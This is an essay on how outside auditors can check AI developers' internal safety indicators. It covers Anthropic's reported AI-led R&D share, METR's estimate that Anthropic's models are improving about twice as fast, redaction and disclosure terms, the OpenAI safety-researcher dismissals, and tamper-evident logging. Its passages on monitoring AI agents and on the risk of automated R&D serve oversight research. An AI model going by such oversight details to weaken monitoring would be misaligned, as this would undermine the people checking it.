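An auditor who has the records can check five things about a reported figure: whether the records exist, whether they cover all the work, whether the raters followed the stated rule, whether someone else's calculation gives the same result, and whether a measure from a different source agrees. The checks go in this order because an auditor learns little by recomputing a percentage from a list that omits a third of the work. The example used here is Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D in August, but the task counts and error rates are hypothetical.

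### Existence and completeness

The auditor tests whether the records exist by picking tasks from the list behind the 26% and asking for the original evidence of each, such as a Slack message, an agent log or a code change. The evidence should date from August, not from the week the auditor arrived. The February records need the same check, because the rise from under 1% depends on both months.

To test completeness, an auditor works in the other direction. Financial auditors look for missing sales by starting with delivery notes and checking that each delivery appears in the sales ledger. An auditor of the automation index would start with a source the raters did not use, perhaps the compute ledger or the shared codebase, and check that each job or code change belongs to a task on the list. If the auditor picks 60 jobs or changes at random and all of them belong to listed tasks, the list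 probably omits less than 5% of that kind of work.

An auditor who samples from a list of tasks cannot correct for work missing from the list, however large the sample. Suppose the list holds 10,000 tasks, of which Claude led 26%, and another 5,000 tasks left no record. Claude's true share could be anywhere from 17% (2,600 of 15,000), if people led all the missing tasks, to 51% (7,600 of 15,000), if Claude led them all. Rating all 10,000 listed tasks again would not narrow that range.

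It is hard to tell whether the reported share is too high or too low. An agent logs everything it does, while an hour of thinking at a whiteboard leaves no record, which would make the share too high. But Anthropic built the index partly from workplace messages, and people may not mention a routine job that an agent finished overnight, which would lower the share.

### The ratings

Next the auditor draws tasks at random from the list and has people rate them again by the written definition. For a share p in a sample of n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

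margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a share of 0.26, a sample of 300 tasks gives a margin of about 5 percentage points either way. A margin of 2 points takes about 1,850 tasks. At 15 minutes per rating, 300 tasks take 75 hours and 1,850 take more than 460, or nearly 12 weeks for one person. The length of the full list hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample, so a company with ten times as many tasks would need about the same number of ratings.

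This margin covers only the luck of the draw. Mistakes by the original rater come on top of it, and they can be larger. Suppose that Claude, as the rater, recognises 90% of the tasks that AI really led but also wrongly marks 10% of all other tasks as AI-led. Then:

reported share = 0.90 × true share + 0.10 × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share when the reported share is 26% gives:

true share = (0.26 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20

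In an example where AI led 20 of 100 tasks, the rater correctly identifies 18 of them but wrongly counts 8 of the other 80, so the reported figure is 26%. The rater is right about 90 of the 100 tasks, yet the figure is nearly a third too high. Most of the errors are false alarms, because four times as many tasks could produce one as could be missed. If the rater still caught 90% of AI-led tasks and reported 26%, the true share would be about 25% with a false alarm rate of 5%, and about 15% with a rate of 15%.

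Anthropic's February figure offers some reassurance about false alarms. A rater that wrongly marked 10% of other work as AI-led would produce a figure of about 10% even in a month when AI led nothing, and Anthropic reported less than 1% for February. If the same rater followed the same instructions in both months, its false-alarm rate in February must have been below 1%. But its August rate could be much higher, because errors are most likely near the boundary and about two-thirds of the August tasks were at AL3, just below it. An auditor would therefore want an error rate for each month, and a new one whenever Anthropic changes the rating model.

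Only human ratings can supply those error rates. Running Claude over the same tasks a second time mostly measures its consistency. If it mistakes close direction for a general instruction, it will probably do so again, and the two sets of ratings will match even though both are wrong. Claude also did much of the work it rates and may have written some of the records, so if a record overstates Claude's part, the rating could too. The human raters should know the work and rate it before they see Claude's ratings.

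Raters will make mistakes as well, so two people should rate each task independently. If two careful raters often disagree, the definition is too vague, and the auditor should say so before reporting any error rate for Claude.

Choosing the sample deliberately also makes the estimate more precise for the same number of ratings. A plain random sample of 300 tasks would include only about 78 that Claude marked as AI-led. The auditor could instead draw 150 tasks with that mark and 150 without it, then weight each group by its real size. In the example with a true share of 20%, this narrows the margin from about 4.5 points to 2.7.

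### The calculation and the published wording

Recomputing the figure usually takes less effort than other tests, and it does find errors. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. The survey covered only 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so each answer accounted for about six percentage points.

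The auditor should then compare the result with the company's published wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August risk report. The public version acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

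The public wording was consistent with 1.97, so an auditor who checked only for false statements would have had to pass it. But under Anthropic's own policy, a doubling is one of the conditions for dramatic acceleration, so readers had good reason to care whether the figure was well below 2 or close to it. A useful audit conclusion should cover both whether a figure is correct and how the company presents it.

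### A measure from another source

The last test is whether the reported figure agrees with a different kind of evidence. That evidence has to come from different records, because two measures taken from the same Slack messages would share the same gaps. For the automation index, an obvious candidate is the amount of code staff produce.

In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what that amount might imply. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, because researchers also read, plan and interpret results. Kwa therefore used a standard economic formula for anything that needs two inputs:

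research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents are based on the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If AI doesn't help with the other half, an eightfold rise in code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. The result changes little if coding can replace other work more or less easily than in the formula.

The quality of the code matters much more. In an early METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. At Kwa's rough central value of 1.83, the real increase in code is 4.4 times and the formula gives about 2.1. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that, after adjusting for length, about half of it could have very little value. On those assumptions, the formula gives about 1.6. Kwa says his conclusion is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

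The company's pace of R&D rises by less than its researchers' speed, because researchers still have to wait for compute to run experiments. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the pace of R&D rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. Under that formula, if researchers work 2.8 times as fast, R&D moves about 1.8 times as fast.

This comparison could not confirm the 26%, because code output might grow eightfold while people closely directed every task, in which case nearly all the work would be at AL3. It is more useful for detecting a wrong figure. If the index had risen to 26% while code output, experiments and spending on agents had not grown, an auditor would have good reason to suspect the ratings.

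### METR's review of a staff survey

METR's review of 8 May 2026 mostly tested Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The sample size alone is a serious problem, because even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all answered no, as many as 17% of the wider staff could have disagreed. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

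Yet METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. By May it had other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had been forced to rely on Anthropic's report alone.

METR was right to judge the conclusion separately from the method behind it. An auditor who reports only that a conclusion is correct leaves the company free to use the same weak method next time, when the conclusion may be wrong. METR therefore asked for larger surveys with finer answer options, and for other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

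### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, is the fullest test so far of an internal indicator. It examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and did not cover the 26% figure. In May, METR had to judge whether Anthropic's evidence was good enough, but in the autumn it could make its own estimate from the company's data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff.

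According to the summary that thezvi quotes, Anthropic supplied most of what METR asked for:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks, the answers used for grading, and what the agents spent on the tasks;
- historical data on how efficient training had become and how strong the models were after pre-training and after reinforcement learning;
- training compute, headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
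- staff surveys on the benefits of AI, lines of code, and spending on agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on a wide range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones.

METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed people on the subject. They collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. This must have saved METR a lot of time, but it also meant that Anthropic's staff assembled much of the evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems. This limited METR's ability to search for missing records.

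METR did not run the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa, neither requested nor received access to them. It could recompute the trend and examine some of the graded answers, but it could not repeat the benchmark tests. The trend would be unaffected if Anthropic's scores were too high by the same amount for every model, but it would change if only the newest scores were too high, for example because those models had trained on material similar to the tests.

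The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models from when most Anthropic employees could use them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. The index infers a model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it can do, so an assumption about how difficulty is distributed can stretch or compress parts of the scale. When METR changed that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The table shows how much the result depends on the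 method.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The Haiku 5.5 documentation, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's analyses with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

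The result of 1.4 deserves more attention than it has had. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the old pace look too slow and the ratio too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. However, newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend seem more plausible than a single jump.

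All of these estimates concern tasks that are well specified and easy to grade. METR acknowledges that progress on messier work may have accelerated less. Its overall judgement of about 2 times also draws on non-benchmark evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

Most of METR's team concluded that the pace had about doubled, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions internal disagreements and adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. Disclosing the disagreement helps, but each member's own estimate would have been more informative, because a team split between 1.8 and 2.2 times is very different from one split between 1.2 and 3. The assessors do not seem to have found only what they expected. According to thezvi, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted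 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

No record shows how fast Anthropic would have advanced without AI, so METR had to use its judgement. It first considered faster growth in training compute, and is confident that this does not explain the acceleration. It then attributed perhaps about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but judged that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of it. On this estimate, Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

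The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR stresses that it is uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed to the speed-up, though the two researchers whose views Brinsa recounts could both be right about their own teams. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The other said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

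There is also a precedent for an acceleration with a different main cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. This supports the view that AI progress can speed up suddenly. It also shows that a better kind of model can produce a steeper curve, whether people or AI systems invented it.

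Kwa's calculation provides a rough cross-check. Based on code output in the spring, it suggested that AI had made R&D about 1.8 times as fast, while METR's figures for October imply that AI added about 70% to the old pace. The estimates are encouragingly close, but they cover different periods, both come from METR staff using Anthropic's data, and Kwa's falls considerably if much of the new code is worthless.

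METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, such as limits on data, compute for experiments or further improvements in algorithms, and found no evidence of significant ones. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of several obstacles changed more than once as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. A longer assessment might well have changed its view again.

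### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in the Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. The Indian Express notes that their twelvefold estimate for October was double what they had reported a few months earlier for a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to vote, and a few very high answers can raise an average.

More careful polling would remove some of these defects but not the main one, which is that people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without AI. METR tested this in early 2025 in a trial with experienced open-source programmers. AI tools made them 20% slower, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), but Kwa notes that they thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then and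 people have learned to use them, so the trial is no guide to how much AI helps today, but it does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

A new trial would be the natural way to replace such guesses, but trials have become harder to run. METR started a second one in August 2025, and Becker and colleagues concluded that its data were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the trial is likely to underestimate its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not reliably measure how long people spent on a task when they had several agents working at once.

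Even if the staff are right about the work they had in mind when they voted, the overall speedup may be much smaller. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, all the work together takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.54 of the old time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. The extra output may also be worth less, because a researcher who could once try one idea a week presumably chose the best one, and the ninth and tenth ideas are less likely to work.

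A true twelvefold gain across all of a researcher's work is hard to reconcile with METR's other evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, such a gain would make the company advance about 3.9 times as fast, well above the 3 times that METR regards as a plausible high value. The polls may still be useful for tracking trends. If Anthropic asked the same people the same question every quarter, a sudden change in the answers would be worth investigating, even though nobody should believe the size of the gain they report.

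### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, responded on the day of publication. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

His agreement has some value because he has seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted. But it may also serve the company's interest. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may be pleased to hear that its models are improving twice as fast, whatever they think of the risk.

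Outside criticism has mostly been about the size of the effect and how little of the evidence readers can check. Lorica lists the limits on METR's access and the wide range of estimates, but considers the central finding significant. Brinsa mainly objects that the public sees so little and sees it so late. thezvi found the acceleration unsurprising and thought METR should have expected it. The strongest challenge to the figure of 2 is still METR's own result of 1.4.

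McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The quiet period after the share offering may delay it. Anthropic could use the analysis to explain the gap between 1.4 and 1.9, because it can rescore its older models with its current methods and check whether the earlier results were too low.

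## Confidentiality, redaction and what may be published

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration of Anthropic's research. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. An auditor needs separate permissions to see a record and to publish it. Companies have several good reasons for secrecy, but most apply only to publication.

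| Interest | Does it stop the auditor from seeing the record? | Does it stop the auditor from publishing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | No, if the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement | Yes, for the details |
| Findings that would help others go faster | Rarely | Yes for methods, less clearly for totals |
| Security of weights and systems | Only for copies of the weights and the most sensitive designs | Yes, until the company has fixed the weakness |
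| Staff and customer privacy | Often for customer data, seldom for staff records | Yes, for anything that identifies a person |
| Competition law | No, though it can stop a rival from seeing the record | Sometimes, if rivals could use the figures to coordinate |
| Securities law | No, though the auditor may not trade on what it learns | It affects timing and wording more than content |

American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing the secret to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement does not normally end that protection. In practice, an auditor may still carry what she learned at one company to its rival. A waiting period between engagements would help, but assessors have few people to spare. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

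Some findings would be harmful to publish no matter who owned them. If Anthropic's records showed that one change to its training method explained most of its speed-up, publishing that finding would let every other developer copy the change. The auditor would still need to see the records to judge what caused the speed-up.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anybody who copies them has the model. An auditor can usually work by sending requests to the model on the company's own machines, so the weights don't have to leave the company. But an auditor has to find weaknesses in the monitoring software, and will want to report them. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and auditors could do the same.

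Privacy limits what an auditor can publish more than what it can see. METR could use Anthropic's data on which staff had contributed to which advances without naming anybody. Customer data is harder to share with an auditor, since the company may have promised its customers not to share it. Legal advice is the clearest case for denying an auditor access altogether, because a company that shows it to an outsider can lose the right to withhold it from a court.

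### Rivals and investors

Competition law does not prevent an auditor from reading one company's compute ledger, but it can restrict sharing those figures with other companies. In the United States and the European Union, rivals can break the law by exchanging information about costs, output or plans that helps them coordinate, even if they never agree on a price. Sharing a log-perplexity score for a released model seems fairly safe, but sharing the size and date of the next training run would be much riskier.

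American antitrust agencies once had guidance on information exchanges that was written for health care but widely followed elsewhere. Under it, they would not normally challenge an exchange if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic drew on at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, and the same year the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a firm that collected and circulated data from competing meat processors. Using a third party is therefore not enough to make an exchange lawful. The frontier developers might have failed the old test anyway, because there are so few of them and one or two could easily hold more than a quarter of the compute.

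An agreement to stop at a common limit is a bigger legal risk than an exchange of figures, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they make. A government-imposed limit would largely avoid this problem. For a voluntary limit, companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. A similar statement about sharing safety indicators would remove much of the doubt.

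Securities law partly favours disclosure. A company that sells shares must tell investors about material risks. Anthropic's filing, for example, includes a warning, quoted by Cotra, about its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But once a company is listed, American law generally punishes half-truths more readily than silence. The Supreme Court drew that distinction for the main rule against securities fraud in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). A listed company's lawyers would scrutinise a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2" in Anthropic's August risk report, and might insist on a franker one or advise publishing no figure at all.

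An auditor may read figures that would move the share price, provided it keeps them confidential and does not trade on them. The American rule against giving selected investors early information makes an exception for people who have agreed to confidentiality. Timing is the bigger problem, because a company will not want a troubling report to appear the week before it sells shares. Auditors should therefore agree on a publication date before anybody knows the findings. METR published on 5 November, the same week that Anthropic's filing became public.

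### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

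METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, the main benchmark trend, and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had received, leaving a summary. According to thezvi, it also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. That redaction matters because METR's tentative finding that no significant bottleneck is in sight is the main reason to expect still faster progress, and readers cannot see the reasoning behind it.

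Anthropic also withheld relevant information from METR itself in a small number of cases where it considered the material too sensitive. METR can tell readers whether a redacted table supports its conclusion only if it has seen the table. Anthropic used a milder precaution for the unreleased models. The Indian Express quotes METR's explanation that names such as "Model 2" are substitutes for different internal codenames, so readers could see how these models performed without learning what Anthropic calls them.

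In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". This reliance is a bigger problem because much of the redacted evidence is ambiguous, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it into an overall assessment. A competent summary would have been nearly as good as the original if the evidence had pointed clearly one way, but another team could read the same pages and reach a different number. METR therefore concedes that its report falls short of transparency about the evidence.

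thezvi takes METR to be implying that the redacted case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. It may be, but METR's published conclusions do not require it. Its overall estimate, after it had weighed all the evidence, stayed close to the published benchmark trend. The hidden evidence may have mattered more in convincing METR that AI caused most of the speed-up.

Sam McCandlish defends the redactions on grounds of safety as well as commercial sensitivity. He argues that a guide to faster AI research would worsen the risks that worry METR. He calls this a trade-off, thinks Anthropic made the right decision, and says the company is still assessing the pros and cons. The safety argument is serious, because if AI research really is accelerating dangerously, there is a strong reason not to publish instructions for accelerating it further.

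But the argument for redaction is strongest when the public most needs the evidence. Redaction also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two reasons decided a particular redaction. A description of an improved training method would help a rival directly, so the argument applies more strongly to it than to total headcount or the growth of spending on agents, which would help much less. Anthropic could give a reason for each redaction and let METR comment on whether it was a good one.

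The amount of redaction has varied widely between METR's projects. In its spring assessment of four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR (2026) received the unredacted text of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its published review covers both the argument and the redactions. METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented".

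A company can also keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in its February risk report. The report relied heavily on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, but gave readers only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A report with no redactions can therefore be less open than a heavily redacted one, so an auditor's statement about redactions should also cover evidence the company left out.

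### What the assessors may publish

The terms for the six METR employees now embedded at Anthropic are considerably better. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News adds that METR may publicly explain the nature of a redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified. The table compares these terms with others that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to.

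| Assessor | What the company can hold back from the public | What the assessor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's November assessment at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Disclose that redactions exist and whether findings depend on them |
| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Information in a few narrow categories | Publish without approval and dispute a redaction |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The results, since Anthropic must permit publication | Publish what Anthropic permits |
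| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | Publish two reports and explain how redactions affect them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Results about models that only OpenAI uses | Publish on the other models it tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Much of the detail, since it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Publish findings as the work proceeds |

If Anthropic's embedded terms had applied to the November assessment, headcount or agent spending would have been much harder to redact, because neither is customer data or architecture. The reported categories of redactable information also don't include findings that would speed up rivals, though the reports may not list every category. It will become clear how narrow the categories are in practice when the embedded team first writes a report that embarrasses Anthropic.

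Apollo's terms are the most carefully drafted of those at OpenAI. According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, each of Apollo's two reports will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also promised not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it could make OpenAI look bad.

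This is a good rule, but hard to enforce. Almost any bad news about an unreleased model will rest on confidential information, so OpenAI will nearly always have a second, permissible reason to remove it. The rule has some force because Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Publishing a report that plainly states its key evidence was removed would embarrass OpenAI almost as much as publishing the evidence.

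Apollo's rule on attestations applies to what it learns in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks. Apollo cannot publish this on her word alone. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, publish it as its own finding. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

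This procedure guards against an employee who is mistaken or holds a grudge, and it makes the company answerable for a definite statement. But OpenAI can learn from a request for an attestation what somebody has said, and if only three engineers knew about the monitor, it will suspect one of them. Apollo could reduce that risk by asking for attestations on a long, standard list of facts, so that the sensitive one would not stand out.

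Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because outsiders can test released models themselves but have no other source of results about internal-only ones. Anthropic let METR publish scores for unreleased models under substitute names, and OpenAI could let Transluce do the same.

Without common standards for such terms, every assessor has to negotiate them alone with a much larger company.

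### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had been involved in investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation.

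Korbak wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. By his account, OpenAI did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job", and he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any. Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the three researchers' letter, as described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

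OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, as well as "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They insisted that the firings were not about raising safety concerns and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company would not give details because it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

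thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. That is not evidence about what happened. Employers do sometimes have good reasons that they cannot publish, and an employee who handles the company's secrets can break a rule with the best intentions. Still, OpenAI is asking people to trust a conclusion whose evidence it keeps secret, which is the very situation that independent checks are supposed to remedy.

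The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. Wang wrote that anybody who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". CNBC reports that Balesni told his followers that former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his characterisation. An engineer who knows that a published figure leaves something out now has a reason to keep quiet when an auditor asks. The auditor will not notice, because the engineer's answer will look much the same as that of someone who does not know.

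The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut its ties with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. But according to thezvi, all three regard those agreements as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise and say that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants hidden. People on the approved lists of contacts at least know that the company has authorised them to talk, while everybody else is worse off.

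Clearer rules would protect both sides. Before an assessment begins, the company could state in writing which staff may speak, on what subjects, and which documents they may show, and could promise to treat anything within those limits as authorised disclosure. If it later disciplines a member of staff for a conversation with the auditor, somebody outside the management chain should review the case, and the auditor should be able to report the disciplinary action. Whistleblower laws add some protection, but employees may have to go to court to establish whether they qualify, which most would rather avoid.

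### Reports for different readers

The simplest remedy is to write more than one version of the report. Anthropic and METR already do this for two audiences, roughly as follows. The company writes a full report and marks each passage it wants to withhold, with a reason. The auditor reads the full text and judges whether each reason holds. The public version omits the marked passages but includes the auditor's statement on what is missing and whether the remaining text gives a fair impression. METR made such a statement when it judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

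A regulator could receive a third version, or the full one, under a confidential reporting system like the one Chan and colleagues propose. European and Californian law already provide for certain confidential safety reports, but regular reporting of internal indicators to officials is still mostly a proposal. Such reporting would make the public much less dependent on METR, because a second group of experts could read the same ambiguous evidence. A second auditor under the same confidentiality terms could serve the same purpose sooner.

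METR's ranges reflect uncertainty, but a company could also publish a coarse range, such as "20 to 30% of tasks", to conceal a precise value. The bands need to be fixed in advance, and they should not end at a threshold that matters. If the threshold were 2, a true value of 1.97 would fall in the band "1.5 to 2", and readers would think the threshold further away than it is. For a figure that close, the auditor should add that the uncertainty range includes 2.

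Delaying publication suits information that soon stops being sensitive. Anthropic has in practice used a short delay, publishing its compute figure for a week in July only in September. The redacted evidence in METR's report could likewise have a release date, perhaps a year away, by which time competitors would probably have made the same discoveries. But a delay does more harm the faster the field moves. If a company doubles the pace at which it improves its models, it makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. A regulator who needs early warning should therefore get the figure immediately, even if the public has to wait.

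### Running the auditor's code inside the company

Sometimes an auditor needs a number from millions of records and has no need to read the records themselves. It can then write a program that does the counting and let the program run where the data are:

1. The company describes the format of its records and supplies a small set of invented ones, so that the auditor can write and test the program.
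2. The company reads the program to make sure it will not copy out anything secret.
3. The program runs on the company's machines, over all the records.
4. Somebody checks that the results contain only totals, and the auditor takes those away.

Medical researchers in England have worked this way since 2020 through a system called OpenSAFELY. They send code to the computers that hold patients' records and receive checked summary results, without downloading the records. OpenAI's summer monitoring test used part of this approach, in that no device left the premises. The full arrangement, in which an auditor's own program computes an indicator and only totals leave, still seems to be only an idea at frontier developers.

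The auditor has to be sure that the company ran the right program on the right data. It helps to watch the run and to plant test records whose correct totals the auditor knows in advance. Some processors can also sign a statement that a particular program ran on them unaltered. None of these checks would catch a company that left out some of its records.

Totals can also reveal confidential information. If a program reports 50 blocked actions across the company and then 47 for everyone except one small team, anybody can work out that the team had 3. The usual precautions are to suppress small counts and limit overlapping queries, or to add a little random noise to each result. That noise would not matter for an indicator such as the share of compute that goes to safety.

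### Stopping a company from rewriting its logs

All these methods assume that nobody has altered the records since the events they describe. A cryptographic commitment can provide evidence of that without revealing the records. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character in the file gives an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or make a second file with the same fingerprint.

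Each night the company would compute a fingerprint for every log entry of the day, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until one was left. It would give this final fingerprint to the auditor or publish it. Months later the auditor could ask for any entry, and the company would hand it over with the few fingerprints needed to recompute the final one. If the result matched, the entry must be the one that existed that night. For a billion agent decisions, about what Anthropic's main platform handles in a month, the proof for one entry needs only about 30 fingerprints, less than a kilobyte. The company would add a random number to each entry before fingerprinting it, because otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short entry and test the guess.

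The technique is old and reliable. Web browsers already depend on public logs of this kind to detect false website certificates. Brundage and colleagues propose cryptographic records of computing work as part of their third assurance level, but nobody outside the companies has reported their use for agent logs or work records. This remedy may offer more benefit for the effort than any other, because a company can start immediately on its own and decide later who may see the records.

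A commitment proves only that a record has not changed. A company could still commit to a false entry, or never log the work at all. The auditor therefore still needs the tests of completeness, though it can be confident that nobody altered the logs shortly before the audit.

### Pooling figures

A last group of remedies would publish an industry-wide total, as Chan and colleagues suggest, without revealing any company's own figure. A government institute or a nonprofit that all the companies trust could pool the figures. There is a precedent in American aviation, where the nonprofit MITRE has pooled safety data from competing airlines since 2007 for a Federal Aviation Administration programme. Each airline can compare itself with the total.

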